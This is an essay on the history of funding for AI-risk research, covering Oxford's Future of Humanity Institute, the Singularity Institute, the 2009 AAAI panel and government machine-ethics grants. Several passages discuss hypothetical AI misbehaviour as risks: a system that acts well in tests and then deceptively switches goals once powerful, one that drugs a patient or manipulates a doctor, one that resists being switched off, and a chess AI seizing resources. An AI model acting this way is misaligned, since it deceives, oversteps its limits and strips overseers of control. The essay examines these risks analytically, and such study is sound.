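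Bostrom had co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 and would probably have written about enhancement anyway, so not all of this was a sacrifice. By about 2010 he and his colleagues had published a great deal on the subject and concluded that catastrophic risks and AI were likely to matter more, so they turned to those, apparently without objection from the Martin School.

The university route had other, clearer drawbacks. Apart from Bostrom, the institute had only three salaried researchers in its early years, and they felt they had to write papers that other academics would recognise as academic. They sometimes took on less relevant topics to bring in funding. Faculty members from outside the institute sat on its appointment panels, which limited whom Bostrom could hire. Between November 2005 and July 2007 the staff produced 40 journal papers, 43 other articles and chapters,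 and five books. Sandberg concedes that they may have done a fair amount of that work to meet grant requirements.

Someone at the institute put the complaint more bluntly on LessWrong. Because private philanthropists did not give enough, "we have to chase academic funding pots", and this forced the researchers into work less relevant to the problems they thought important. Sandberg quotes the comment without saying who wrote it. The writer had views on whom the institute should recruit, so was probably senior. The comment almost certainly dates from 2011 or 2012, because the discussion mentions a conference the institute held in January 2011 and uses the initials that the Singularity Institute dropped in early 2013.

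The writer had a reason to blame the grants, because a reader had just suggested that much less than half of any extra donation would go to research on AI risk, since only Bostrom and Sandberg seemed to be working on it. Another commenter thought hiring was also a problem, because it is hard to get academics to drop their existing work, and guessed that the institute had to hire two or three people to find one as useful as Sandberg or the philosopher Toby Ord. A two-year research post cost about $200,000, and a donor could earmark the money for machine intelligence. At that price, the Singularity Institute's budget of about $500,000 a year would have paid for five researchers at Oxford.

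Amlin's money also led the institute away from its main interests. Insurers all rely on a few complicated models of catastrophes, and Amlin wanted to know whether this could cause many of them to fail at once, much as shared mistakes had caused failures in the financial crisis of 2007–8. The institute worked on the problem, helped develop a scoring system for systemic risk in 2015, and later passed the research on to another Oxford group. Sandberg calls the work useful but "not a natural fit". Amlin is a rare example of a company outside the technology industry paying people who worked on AI risk, but it paid them to study a problem in its own industry.

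### What the institute had produced by 2014

In November 2006 the institute started Overcoming Bias, the group blog from which LessWrong later grew. In July 2008 it held a three-day conference on global catastrophic risks, with Yudkowsky among the speakers. It also launched *Global Catastrophic Risks*, an Oxford University Press book edited by Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković. The book covered AI alongside asteroids, nuclear war and engineered diseases. Sandberg considers the conference a milestone in building an academic community around such risks.

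Right after the conference, the institute co-hosted a one-day workshop on what governments could do. *Record of the Workshop on Policy Foresight and Global Catastrophic Risks* (Tickell 2008) lists 28 participants, including a deputy director from the part of the Cabinet Office that plans for emergencies, an official from the environment department, James Martin and Yudkowsky. The participants' recommendations, none of which mentioned AI, were that the British government should fund more research on the most severe catastrophes that could happen in the next 10 to 50 years, do more to stop the spread of enriched uranium, and promote an international process for assessing dangerous biotechnology.

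This was an unusually good opportunity because, three years after its founding, the institute could get its researchers, its donor and the Singularity Institute's leading thinker into a room with the officials responsible for national emergencies. The advocates may have judged, correctly, that the officials would find superintelligent machines too strange. The Cabinet Office was about to publish a register of risks for the next five years, and one participant had to point out that some of the greatest dangers were more than 15 years away. Still, the recommendation on severe catastrophes was broad enough to cover AI and could easily have named it.

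The subject does not seem to have embarrassed people at the university. In May 2010 Newman told readers of *Times Higher Education*, a magazine for British academics, that the institute was trying to ensure that any superintelligent machine would have a "friendly goal system". Yudkowsky had been using very similar language for years. The article presented this work as one of several topics at a school that also studied climate change and migration.

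AI became one of the institute's main subjects between 2009 and 2012. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risk, and its chapter on AI grew until it became a separate book, *Superintelligence* (2014). He circulated an early draft in January 2011 at the institute's first conference explicitly about AI, where Demis Hassabis of the newly founded DeepMind gave a talk. In December 2012 the institute held another AI conference alongside the annual conference of researchers trying to build AGI. In September 2013 it hosted a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, where Stuart Russell gave the keynote and the philosopher Daniel Dennett also took part. The Singularity Institute had apparently never asked Russell to lead a grant application.

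The institute also hired Stuart Armstrong in 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012 to do technical research on AI safety. They worked during the first years of the new future technology programme, which was closer to AI risk than anything the Martin School had funded before. The school's page *The Oxford Martin Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology* gives machine superintelligence as an example of a technology to study in detail. The LessWrong post *New AI risks research institute at Oxford* announced the programme as roughly a spin-off of Bostrom's institute, with Bostrom as director. One reader was delighted that the Singularity Institute's "brand" of research had reached Oxford. People from the Singularity Institute had visited and joined the discussions that led to a paper by Armstrong on keeping an AI confined.

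The same programme's grant paid for work on superintelligence and also for research on jobs, a more immediate and much more conventional subject. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne used it to estimate how many jobs computers might take over, and arrived at the famous figure of 47%, which Sandberg says people often misunderstand.

Academic funding probably delayed the institute's work on AI by a few years, but the Singularity Institute, which did not depend on grant panels, did not start a technical research programme much sooner. It had thought about AI all along, but it held its first mathematical workshop in November 2012, after Oxford had hired both Armstrong and Dewey.

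### Two readings of the closure

In 2020 the Faculty of Philosophy stopped the institute from hiring or raising money. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and on 16 April 2024 Oxford closed the institute.

People who think universities can't house this kind of work have good evidence. One administrator invented a unit called "the Oxford", equal to 308 emails, the number it took to get a small grant into the institute's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. In 2018 Open Philanthropy gave the institute £13.3 million, then the largest donation in the faculty's history, and much of it remained unspent because the faculty could not or would not handle the hiring. During the pandemic Jan Kulveit, a researcher there, was offered money to extend his forecasts to the whole world, but the university found it too difficult to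 accept, partly because he would have spent it on outside software engineers. The institute's AI governance team, its largest, left Oxford in 2021 to escape the faculty's restrictions.

Others blame the way Bostrom ran the institute. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former senior member of staff, wrote that in his time it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Owen Cotton-Barratt, who led its programme for young researchers, resigned in August 2021 with a letter accusing Bostrom of putting his own research ahead of relations with the university. Some of the offences were trivial. Asterisk reports that the institute bought a guest a SIM card and forgot to cancel it, leaving the faculty to pay the monthly charges. Sandberg admits that he and his colleagues put too little effort into university politics.

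The second explanation fits better with the other research the faculty was willing to house. The Global Priorities Institute, which studied similarly large questions in a more conventional academic style, was still operating there when Bostrom's institute closed. Within four months of the closure, Oxford announced a new laboratory in the same faculty for "big-picture thinking" about AI. A defender of Bostrom could fairly reply that both were tamer than his institute, and that a university which tolerates only tame versions is not much use. But that objection is about how much eccentricity Oxford would tolerate, and it doesn't show that Oxford rejected the subject.

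(An offensive email about race that Bostrom had sent in 1996 became public in January 2023, and the university suspended him while it investigated. The freeze on hiring had begun more than two years earlier. By Bostrom's account, the university told him that the email had nothing to do with the closure.)

The closure is weak evidence about what was possible before 2014. Oxford kept a three-year project going for nearly 19 years, and the worst trouble came after the institute had grown from four researchers to around 40 staff and become rich. Niel Bowerman, the institute's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, told Ough that the faculty's "currency" was peer-reviewed papers in prestigious journals, while the institute's was "cool ideas that could improve the world". Ough thinks this mismatch grew as the institute attracted money that came with fewer obligations. The early researchers resented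 having to write for other academics, but doing so may have helped them stay on decent terms with their hosts.

### Who could have taken this route?

The first of the four questions is whether anyone paid for comparable work. The Martin School did, putting £2.5 million into Bostrom's institute and the related programme by 2014. It also accepted the question of AI risk, at first only as part of a broad study of the future, but by 2011 it was funding a programme that studied machine superintelligence by name. The EU paid some of the same people, but its call was for research on human enhancement, so a proposal about an intelligence explosion would have been off topic.

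The school's terms were tolerable. It gave money for a few years at a time and wanted high-quality academic work that could influence policy, but there is no sign that it told anyone to avoid AI. The pressure to publish would have bothered people at the Singularity Institute who thought some results too dangerous to release, but it might not have stopped them, since researchers can usually choose which results to write up.

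Credentials were a much bigger obstacle. Bostrom had a doctorate, an Oxford post and a colleague who knew that Martin was about to give money away, and Yudkowsky had none of these. Sandberg complains that Oxford made it practically impossible to hire people from outside conventional academia, so an appointment panel would almost certainly have rejected Yudkowsky. He could still take part as a guest, and he wrote a paper with Bostrom on the ethics of AI for a Cambridge University Press handbook. The Singularity Institute could not have become an Oxford institute, but at least from 2011, someone with a doctorate who wanted to work on AI risk could realistically have looked for a university post instead of joining the Singularity Institute.

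That would have freed such a person from relying on Thiel's or Tallinn's goodwill, but most of the salary would still have come from a technologist's fortune. Nobody who has described the founding of Bostrom's institute mentions another backer who was ready to pay for it in 2005. If Martin had given his money to another university, Bostrom could perhaps have run a smaller group on grants like ENHANCE and worked on AI in the time left over.

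## The AI profession's own review of long-term risk, 2008 to 2009

A public agency deciding whether to pay for research on controlling advanced AI would naturally have asked AI researchers for their views. Those views around 2009 are on record because the field's main professional society, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), held a review. Its president, the Microsoft researcher Eric Horvitz, set up a Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures in 2008 and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. Two panel members, Grosz and Stone (2018), write in *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact* that he intended it mainly as a reflection within the field.

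Horvitz also wanted to answer people outside the field. He said in The New York Times' *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009) that "sooner or later we would have to make some sort of statement", because technologists were talking so loudly about intelligent machines. He compared their ideas to the Rapture, the belief of some Christians that God will suddenly take the faithful to heaven. The article's main example of such a technologist was Ray Kurzweil. The Singularity Institute had associated itself with Kurzweil through its Summit, so Horvitz may well have counted the advocates among the people he was answering.

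Even so, the panel's assignment was close to the advocates' question. AAAI asked the members to consider machines that match or surpass human intelligence, respond to concerns about losing control of them, and consider whether research guidelines would help. In the assignment, AAAI mentioned Good's idea of an intelligence explosion by name.

The panel had 25 members, including Andrew Ng, Sebastian Thrun and Tom Mitchell, all leading figures in machine learning or robotics. No member came from the Singularity Institute or the Future of Humanity Institute. Wallach and Allen, who had just published a book on machine ethics, noted in *More on the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009) that nobody from that field had taken part either. Stuart Russell, whose textbook would discuss friendly AI later that year, was not a member.

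The members talked by phone and email for several months, and on 21 and 22 February 2009 nineteen of them met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the risks of genetic engineering. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, acknowledged that they liked the symbolism but thought the two situations were very different. The biologists had recently halted some experiments on a technique that was advancing fast, while AI researchers described their field's progress as somewhat disappointing.

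### The interim findings

Horvitz and Selman published their interim report, only a few pages long, in August 2009. The subgroup on pace, concerns and control dealt with the advocates' question. The chairs reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control. The subgroup suggested telling people outside the field that such outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists felt comfortable.

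The chairs did not give that explanation themselves. Their remark about disappointing progress came closest. Slow progress is a reason to expect a long wait for very capable machines, but it doesn't show that people will be able to control them when they arrive.

In the same passage, Horvitz and Selman reported that members still saw value in more research on "understanding and verifying" the behavior of complex computer systems, to reduce unexpected outcomes. Some members also wanted researchers to define "intelligence explosion" better and to distinguish different kinds of self-accelerating machine. They expected technical work to clarify how likely each kind was and what risks it carried. This support for further research was the part of the report that could help an advocate seeking a grant.

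Another subgroup was originally meant to study "potentially disruptive advances". IJCAI (2009), the international AI conference where panel members briefed their colleagues on 15 July, still described the subgroup's subject as the nature and timing of such advances. By August the chairs were calling it "shorter-term challenges", which covered privacy, cooperation between people and machines, systems that can explain their reasoning, and malware that might secretly learn about its victims over long periods. The remaining subgroup considered ethical and legal issues, such as who is liable when an autonomous system does something costly, and what it means for a machine to act as if it cares.

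Several of these topics, especially privacy, later mattered a great deal to AI ethics researchers. Mitchell told The New York Times that he went into the meeting very optimistic about AI and came out wanting to be more outspoken, particularly about the vast amounts of personal data people were collecting. The review therefore made at least one prominent researcher more worried about present harms, though not about extinction.

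Not everyone involved shared the "overall skepticism". David McAllester, who chaired the subgroup on control, expected machines to improve themselves repeatedly in what he called an "AI chain reaction". Fortnow (2009) reported in *The Singularity* that McAllester thought computers could outthink humans within a couple of decades and definitely would eventually. Fortnow, a complexity theorist, thought it would never happen. McAllester later told a correspondent that many people had supported the report's wording, but that he would not dismiss a chain reaction in the next few decades and was trying his hardest to bring one about. The chairs of the other two subgroups spoke at the July briefing, but McAllester was not listed as a speaker.

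### A closed door or an opening?

The profession seems to have left its review of AI risk unfinished. The Times had told its readers to expect a report later in 2009, and the chairs called their August text "interim". When Springer reprinted that text three years later in *Singularity Hypotheses*, a volume of scholarly essays, Horvitz and Selman (2012) wrote in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* that the final report had still not come out. AAAI's page on the panel still offers only the chairs' report and the slides from the briefing. Nobody seems to have followed up the suggestion to define an intelligence explosion under the society's name.

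The panel's successor was a hundred-year study of AI, which Horvitz proposed to Stanford early in 2014 and the university launched that December. Grosz chaired its first standing committee and Stone its first study panel, which reported in 2016 on specialised AI in North American cities. Two years later Grosz and Stone still described a general-purpose AI capability as science fiction. That is good evidence that some members of the 2009 panel found the advocates' premise implausible, and that better phrasing would not have won them over.

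In *Reflections and Framing*, his founding memo for the Stanford study, Horvitz (2014) gave a more favourable account of the 2009 panel. He wrote that it had discussed how to specify and verify safe behaviour in autonomous systems, and that advances in this area would bear on concerns about losing control of intelligent machines. He had an interest in making the panel look far-sighted, but the 2009 text largely supports him, because its call for research on verification immediately follows the sceptical passage about loss of control. Panel member Oren Etzioni had already raised the issue in 1994, when he and Daniel Weld argued that society would reject autonomous agents unless there were credible means of making them safe.

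The advocates could plausibly have described their problem, honestly, as one of verification, which means proving mathematically that a program has certain properties instead of merely testing it. Yudkowsky had been thinking along these lines for years. MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013) quotes a 2005 message in which he compared an AI that rewrites itself to a computer chip whose design engineers have proved correct. His reason was that errors accumulate. Suppose each rewrite carries an independent 0.1% chance of corrupting the system's goals. After a thousand rewrites, the chance that the goals are still intact is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. Proofs avoid this problem because, if the underlying logic is consistent, a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as a proof of ten.

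So calling the work "verification" would not have been misleading, but verification covers only part of the problem. A proof shows that a system meets its specification, and the specification may be wrong. Russell and Norvig's textbook gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner whose goal is to clean up as much dirt as possible. It can do well by repeatedly dumping out its dirt and cleaning it up again. Its designers could prove that it pursues this goal perfectly, and the floor would still be dirty. MIRI thought that specifying friendliness was much harder than specifying security or safety, because it involves a lot of philosophy. An advocate with a grant for verification would have had to find other funding for the philosophical work, or argue that "understanding" a system's behaviour included it.

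### Who tried to use it?

There is little sign that the advocates saw an opportunity. Some of the Singularity Institute's online followers came across the interim report late, and one complained of finding nothing to justify the panel's confidence. Another later remembered it, roughly, as a statement that some people think powerful AI might be a risk, but it isn't. That is a fair summary of the report's tone, but it omits the recommendation that could have led to funding.

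Steve Omohundro made the first clear attempt to present AI risk as a verification problem at the Future of Humanity Institute's conference in December 2012. He argued that a system built only to win at chess might break into computers and rob banks to get more resources, and he called for formal methods that could prove systems safe.

In October 2013, when staff of the renamed institute met Karnofsky and Amodei to discuss strategy, Muehlhauser mentioned in passing that the institute was "trying out grant writing to see if that works". The transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), doesn't record which funders he had in mind. His remark seems to be the earliest evidence that the institute pursued grants, 13 years after its founding. Muehlhauser also said that technical research got much more traction with academics than strategy research did.

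The same conversation suggests what a technically minded grant reviewer might have objected to. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, doubted that formal proof suited something as complicated as general AI, and suggested statistical guarantees instead. Yudkowsky replied that such guarantees fail when circumstances change. He imagined an AI that wants to see smiles and at first can get them only by making people happy. It would produce happiness in ten thousand tests, then switch to making smiley faces directly once it became powerful enough. Amodei and Steinhardt found this AI strangely brittle and suspected that a system built so badly would fail well before it became dangerous. They did not settle the argument, but reviewers routinely deal with technical disagreements of this kind.

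By 2015 the institute was deliberately avoiding the better-funded topic. Soares (2015), in *MIRI's New Technical Research Agenda*, explained that it chose "uncrowded" questions, and that formal verification for near-future AI systems "already receives significant funding". It preferred problems such as how to build an AI that lets people correct it. This was a sensible way to add work that nobody else would do, and the institute also had intellectual grounds for it, since MIRI (2014) doubted that making AGI safe was just an extension of making ordinary AI safe. But the funding for a neighbouring subject complicates the claim that nobody else would pay. Soares's remark is weaker evidence about what verification researchers could get in 2009, because he was writing in 2015.

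*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), published in AAAI's own magazine, finally took up the panel's recommendation explicitly. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark described their proposals as a natural continuation of efforts like the 2008–09 panel. They divided the work of making AI robust into verification ("Did I build the system right?"), validity ("Did I build the right system?"), security and control, and used these headings for both self-driving cars and machines that surpass human performance at most cognitive tasks.

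Their long-term section included the verification of systems that repeatedly modify themselves. Gödel's incompleteness theorem makes this harder than ordinary verification. A sufficiently powerful formal system cannot, in the obvious way, prove that a system of similar power is reliable without becoming inconsistent, so an AI that relies on proofs has trouble justifying trust in its own successor. The Singularity Institute's first workshop had worked on this kind of self-reference. More than 8,000 people signed an open letter supporting the priorities. The article shows that the advocates' subject could be described in the profession's terms without dropping the long-term part, but by then a famous computer scientist was making the case, and AI had advanced a good deal since 2009.

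### Scholars who would discuss it

Outside computer science, David Chalmers did the most to make the subject respectable. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, reported that academics had largely ignored the intelligence explosion, perhaps because it sounded so speculative, and called their resistance "a shame". He broke Good's idea down into steps that a critic could attack separately:

1. There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
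2. Soon afterwards there will be AI more intelligent than any human.
3. Soon after that there will be AI as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse.

Each step holds only if nothing intervenes, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to build the machines. Chalmers thought human-level AI more likely than not before 2100, but said he would be surprised to see it within three decades. The Singularity Summit probably put off grant officers, but its invitation to Chalmers to speak in 2009 also helped prompt the best-known philosophical paper on the subject.

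The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published Chalmers's paper and invited replies. Chalmers (2012), in *The singularity*, thanked the contributors for their 26 replies. Some were sceptical. In *The singularity*, the neuroscientist Greenfield (2012) set out to provide "reality checks" on his philosophical arguments. Twenty-six replies is a lot for any philosophy paper, which suggests that the earlier silence was partly because nobody of his standing had asked.

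*Singularity Hypotheses*, published by Springer in 2012, includes a chapter by Yudkowsky on friendly AI, and it also prints responses to the AAAI panel. In one, Itamar Arel saw the interim report as a product of the field's disappointment at the lack of a breakthrough, and warned that simply dismissing human-level AI might prove a historic mistake. Horvitz and Selman's chapter also includes a much more relaxed response from Vernor Vinge, who popularised the word "singularity". He thought no one needed to "cry in the wilderness" for help, because more and more people would join the effort anyway.

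The advocates' vocabulary was a handicap. Müller (2014) introduced the papers from the December 2012 Oxford conference in *Risks of general artificial intelligence*, and observed that "singularity" was by then "pretty much discredited in academic circles", apart from Chalmers and the debate around him. Only one of the conference's 39 submissions used the word in its title or subtitle. Reviewers accepted 11 of the 39 in blind review. Müller, one of the organisers, worried that work on machines about which people know so little could end up resembling theology, but he still published the papers in an established AI journal.

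AI researchers were curious too. In August 2013 Russell chaired a panel called "What If We Succeed?" at the international AI conference in Beijing. The panellists included Thrun, who had been at Asilomar; Anders Sandberg of the Future of Humanity Institute; and a recent president of AAAI. The panel was held on a Friday afternoon, after the last contributed talks. Even so, the hall was "entirely full", fuller than for many of the main lectures, according to Bryson (2013), one of the speakers, in *IJCAI 2013 Panel*. The panellists argued, intensely but cordially, about whether humanity ever really faces existential threats.

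None of this cost much. Chalmers already had a professorship, journals do not pay their authors, and the audience that filled a hall in Beijing did not commit to funding anything by attending. The only clear case of outside money is the Oxford conference, which was sponsored by an organisation called Saving Homo Sapiens and a European research network for cognitive systems and robotics. Sponsoring a two-day conference is a much smaller commitment than paying a researcher's salary for three years.

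### From a recommendation to a grant

There is no sign that the AAAI panel had any money to give, so it was not a realistic backer. It matters because it could have strengthened someone else's grant application. For example, a 2010 proposal to study how to verify software that modifies itself could have cited the panel's view that such research would be valuable.

Funders paid for comparable work. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran programmes on high-assurance software, and Russell and colleagues cite two of them as relevant to safe AI. Reviewers would probably have accepted self-modifying software as a topic, since it is a hard and well-defined problem in computer science, but many would have crossed out a paragraph about human extinction. The applicants could have left that paragraph out and still done much of the mathematics that the Singularity Institute took up in 2012. They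 would not have been free to spend the grant on studying what goals a machine should have, and they would have had to publish, though the institute published its mathematical results anyway.

The obstacle was again finding someone to sign the application. Russell could have led the project, and so could McAllester, who ran a computer science institute in Chicago and already believed in the chain reaction. But McAllester was trying to cause one, so he might not have been the ideal person to supervise research on preventing it. With a leader like Russell, the proposal would have had a fair chance, and a grant might have paid for one or two mathematicians. The Singularity Institute's blog, its Summit and Yudkowsky's salary would still have depended on donors.

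## Government grants for machine ethics and robot ethics, 2004 to 2014

Public agencies also funded work close to the question of what a machine's goals should be, which verification leaves open. In November 2004 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) approved $110,631 for a project on machines that take ethics into account. The recipients were Michael Anderson, a computer scientist at the University of Hartford; his wife, Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher at the University of Connecticut; and Chris Armen of Trinity College. The grant was for a neighbouring subject, but it was larger than the sum Thiel would offer the Singularity Institute a year later.

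The Andersons and Armen started from a worry that the early advocates shared. According to the summary in NSF's *SGER* (2005), they thought that relying on machine intelligence to change the world "without some restraint can be dangerous", and that scientists had done little serious work on the problem. They promised two prototype programs, a position paper, a website and an AAAI symposium on machine ethics. Hibbard submitted his call for a political movement on superintelligent machines to that symposium, so public money supported a meeting that drew at least one paper on the advocates' question.

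These were the main public grants in the area over the next ten years:

| Sponsor | Period | Sum | Recipients | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US National Science Foundation | 2005–2006 | $110,631 | The Andersons and Armen | Prototype programs that weigh competing duties |
| European Union (ETHICBOTS) | 2004 call | No figure | University of Naples Federico II and nine partners | Identify ethical problems in combining people with software, robots and implants |
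| US Army | 2006–2009 | $290,000 | Ronald Arkin, Georgia Tech | Keep armed robots within the laws of war |
| US Navy | Report in 2008 | No figure | Patrick Lin, George Bekey and Keith Abney, California Polytechnic State University | Examine the risks and ethics of military robots |
| US National Science Foundation | 2011–2015 | $76,243 | University of Hartford | A general method for discovering ethical principles |
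| US Navy | Five years from 2014 | $7.5m | Tufts, Brown, Rensselaer, Georgetown and Yale | Robots that can reason and act ethically |

NSF also gave $266,296 in 2009 to a project on helping the law keep up with robotics, biotechnology and other fast-moving fields, according to Arizona State University's *Keeping ethics on pace with high-tech evolution* (2009).

### What the sponsors wanted

The Army's money went to Arkin, a roboticist who had worked on autonomous systems for twenty years, mostly for military uses. Georgia Tech's *Robot Ethics Proposal Funded By DoD* (2006) explained that he wanted to give armed robots an "artificial conscience" that would hold them to the Geneva Conventions and the rules of engagement. He hoped they might behave more humanely than soldiers under stress.

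Arkin's final report to the Army, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (2009), described a design with four parts. The first blocks an unethical action after the robot has selected it, and the second builds ethical limits into the robot's behaviours from the start. The third changes the robot's later behaviour if it does something wrong, roughly as guilt might. The fourth tells human operators what they will be responsible for if they deploy the robot.

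Arkin also surveyed soldiers, policymakers, roboticists and the public. More than half the respondents found it unacceptable for an autonomous robot to kill, but 59% thought such a robot should have the right to refuse an order it found unethical. He took this to mean that ethical behaviour might matter more than human control. Someone worried about AI risk would be wary of that conclusion, because a machine that overrules people is safe only if its judgement is good.

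The Navy's first project was a broad review. Lin, Bekey and Abney (2008), in *Autonomous Military Robotics*, said they wanted to guide research on such robots, not "encumber" it, and to head off a public backlash like the one against genetically modified food. They briefly considered "Terminator" scenarios, in which machines turn on people, as a possible reason to slow the research. They thought the military might someday have to take that option seriously, but they put this on the "distant horizon" and decided it didn't need much discussion.

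The Navy's 2014 grant was far larger, at $1.5 million a year, which was close to MIRI's total revenue for 2013. Paul Bello of the Office of Naval Research told Tucker, in *Now The Military Is Going To Build Robots That Have Morals*, that researchers were already trying to catch up on the ethics of self-driving cars, and that he didn't want the same to happen in the military. Even an unarmed robot might have to choose whom to evacuate first in a disaster. Tufts University's *Moral Competence in Computational Architectures for Robots* describes a planned system in which a fast program flags ethically charged situations and slower ones reason about them. The system would also produce proofs and arguments to justify its choices to people.

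In Europe, ETHICBOTS was mainly a way to bring researchers together. CORDIS lists robotics laboratories, a media school and a theological institute in Lugano among its partners. Their subjects included the accountability of autonomous systems, social discrimination and unintended uses in war, and they hoped to shift attention "from limitation to encouragement, guidance, and promotion" of responsible research, according to CORDIS. A later EU project, RoboLaw, looked for a legal and ethical basis for robotics, including bionics and neural interfaces, according to its *Regulating Emerging Robotic Technologies in Europe*.

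Much of this money, then, was meant to help society accept robots. NSF's *EAGER* (2011) justified the University of Hartford's second award partly on the grounds that the work should "alleviate concerns with autonomous systems and bolster society's support" for developing them. An applicant who thought advanced AI might kill everyone would have been a poor fit for that goal. But in 2004 the Singularity Institute still planned to build a friendly AI, so it could honestly have presented its research as a way to make AI safe enough to use.

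### How the reminder robot works

In their essay collection *Machine Ethics*, Anderson and Anderson distinguish the field from the ethics of people who use machines. Their best-known system decides when to remind a patient to take medicine. It has to balance three duties: doing the patient good, preventing harm and respecting the patient's right to decide. A robot that nags a patient may improve their health while violating that right.

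The Andersons had a program learn the balance from examples. They began with a similar problem, in which a patient refuses treatment and a health worker must either accept the refusal or try to change the patient's mind again. They scored both options on each duty, from −2 for severely violating it to +2 for satisfying it as fully as possible. This produced 18 possible cases in which one option was ethically better. They gave the program the answers to four, and it found a rule that also gave the answers they believed ethicists would agree on in the other 14. The rule was to try to change the patient's mind again if the refusal is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either cause any harm or deprive the patient of a great deal of benefit.

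They then reused the rule for reminders. A doctor enters the time of the dose, the most harm that missing it could do and how long that harm would take to develop, along with similar figures for lost benefit. As time passes, the program raises the score for reminding the patient and lowers the score for staying silent.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the dose is due at 10 a.m. and missing it would cause harm of 2 on the scale by 2 p.m. At 11 a.m., reminding the patient scores 0.5 and staying silent scores −0.5, a difference of 1. At noon the scores are 1 and −1. If the robot may interfere with the patient's choice only once the difference reaches 2, it gives the reminder at noon. If missing the drug could cause the same harm within an hour, it would give the reminder at 10:30. If the patient ignores the reminder, the robot uses a similar calculation to decide when to alert the doctor.

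In *Robot Be Good*, Anderson and Anderson (2010) describe programming the principle into Nao, a small humanoid robot that could find the patient, bring the medicine and email the doctor. They believed it was the first robot to act on an ethical principle.

### Why a superintelligent system is a different problem

The reminder robot is safe largely because it can do so little. It can remind the patient, wait or contact the doctor, and it cannot give itself new options. It uses the doctor's estimate of the harm. Ethicists can check all 18 cases by hand, and a nurse can switch the robot off if something goes wrong.

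A much more capable system with the same duties might find other ways to prevent harm, such as slipping the drug into the patient's tea or persuading the doctor to enter different numbers. Its makers never scored these actions, so they can't assume that the learned rule will handle them sensibly. The system might also stop the nurse from switching it off, since it can't prevent harm once it is off. Omohundro predicted this kind of self-protection in 2008.

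If the system can rewrite itself, its makers also need some assurance that later versions will keep the principle. Yampolskiy and Fox (2014), in *Safety engineering for artificial general intelligence*, challenged scientists to build systems with human-friendly values "that they provably retain, even under recursive self-improvement". Nao's designers encoded the finished principle in its program, so they did not face this problem.

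The Andersons sensibly thought that machines should not make autonomous decisions where ethicists disagree. This safeguard can work in a nursing home, where a robot can leave a difficult choice to the staff. It would be much harder to apply to a system that managed a large part of an economy, because ethicists disagree about many of the things it would affect.

The two subjects still overlap, since both require people to turn human values into something a machine can use. The Andersons showed how easily a programmer could do this with one simple theory, that the right action is the one that produces the most pleasure. For each action, the program multiplies the intensity of each affected person's pleasure or displeasure by its duration and probability, then adds up the results. It picks the action with the highest total. The Andersons rejected this as a complete theory because it could allow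 one person to be sacrificed for the benefit of others, but a programmer who accepted it would still have to decide whose pleasure to count.

A Singularity Institute paper, *Which consequentialism?* (Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton, 2009), covered a similar subject. It examined the many versions of the view that only consequences matter, and the choices each version leaves open. It also compared human-level machines built to follow such a theory with people who profess it. The comparison matters because people who say they believe in maximising pleasure usually have scruples that stop them from acting on its worst implications, and a machine might lack those scruples.

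### Why the contacts stayed thin

The advocates did address machine ethicists directly. Shulman and colleagues presented both of their 2009 papers, including a three-page paper on superintelligence, at a conference in Tokyo. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky began with near-future AI issues before turning to machines that approach human intelligence, which was a good way to reach readers who worked on present-day systems.

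Contact went the other way too. Arkin presented one of his Army-funded papers at the first conference on artificial general intelligence, in Memphis in March 2008. Goertzel, then at the Singularity Institute, helped to organise the conference. In 2014 Omohundro welcomed the Navy's $7.5 million grant, telling Tucker that human lives would depend on the decisions of military systems.

But these exchanges don't seem to have led to a joint project or grant application. One reason is that many machine ethicists wanted to calm the fear that the advocates wanted people to take seriously. According to UConn Today's *The Ethical Robot*, the Andersons wanted above all to refute the science-fiction picture of robots harming people. They also warned in *Robot Be Good* that the future of AI was at stake, because people might reject intelligent robots altogether if they suspected them of behaving unethically.

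Another reason is that the two groups expected different kinds of machines. The U.S. Army's *Seeking the ethical robot* reports that Arkin saw no chance of giving robots human moral reasoning soon, and that he recommended narrow uses such as clearing rooms and guarding perimeters. A researcher with those expectations had little practical use for a theory of superintelligence.

The advocates also made only a modest effort. Their three pages in a Tokyo conference volume were unlikely to change a field, especially since other researchers rarely cited their institute. Organising a workshop with the Andersons or offering to help with their next grant application would probably have achieved more, but donors already funded the institute, so its staff had no pressing need for allies in a neighbouring field.

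### Could the advocates have won a grant?

NSF's *Grant Proposal Guide* (2004) allowed applications from US non-profit research laboratories and similar organisations, not only universities. Even scientists with no employer might be eligible if they could show they were capable of doing the work. The Singularity Institute could therefore plausibly have applied in its own name, with Yudkowsky as the researcher, unless a particular programme had stricter rules.

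It could also have applied to Small Grants for Exploratory Research, the NSF scheme that funded the Andersons. In October 2003 NSF doubled the scheme's maximum award to $200,000, and its *Grant Proposal Guide* (2003) invited proposals for "preliminary work on untested and novel ideas". NSF staff judged these proposals without outside reviewers, so an applicant mainly had to convince one person. The same programme officer, Ephraim Glinert, handled both of the University of Hartford's awards listed above. This weakens the argument that an odd cause can get its first money only from a rich individual because other funders need a panel to agree.

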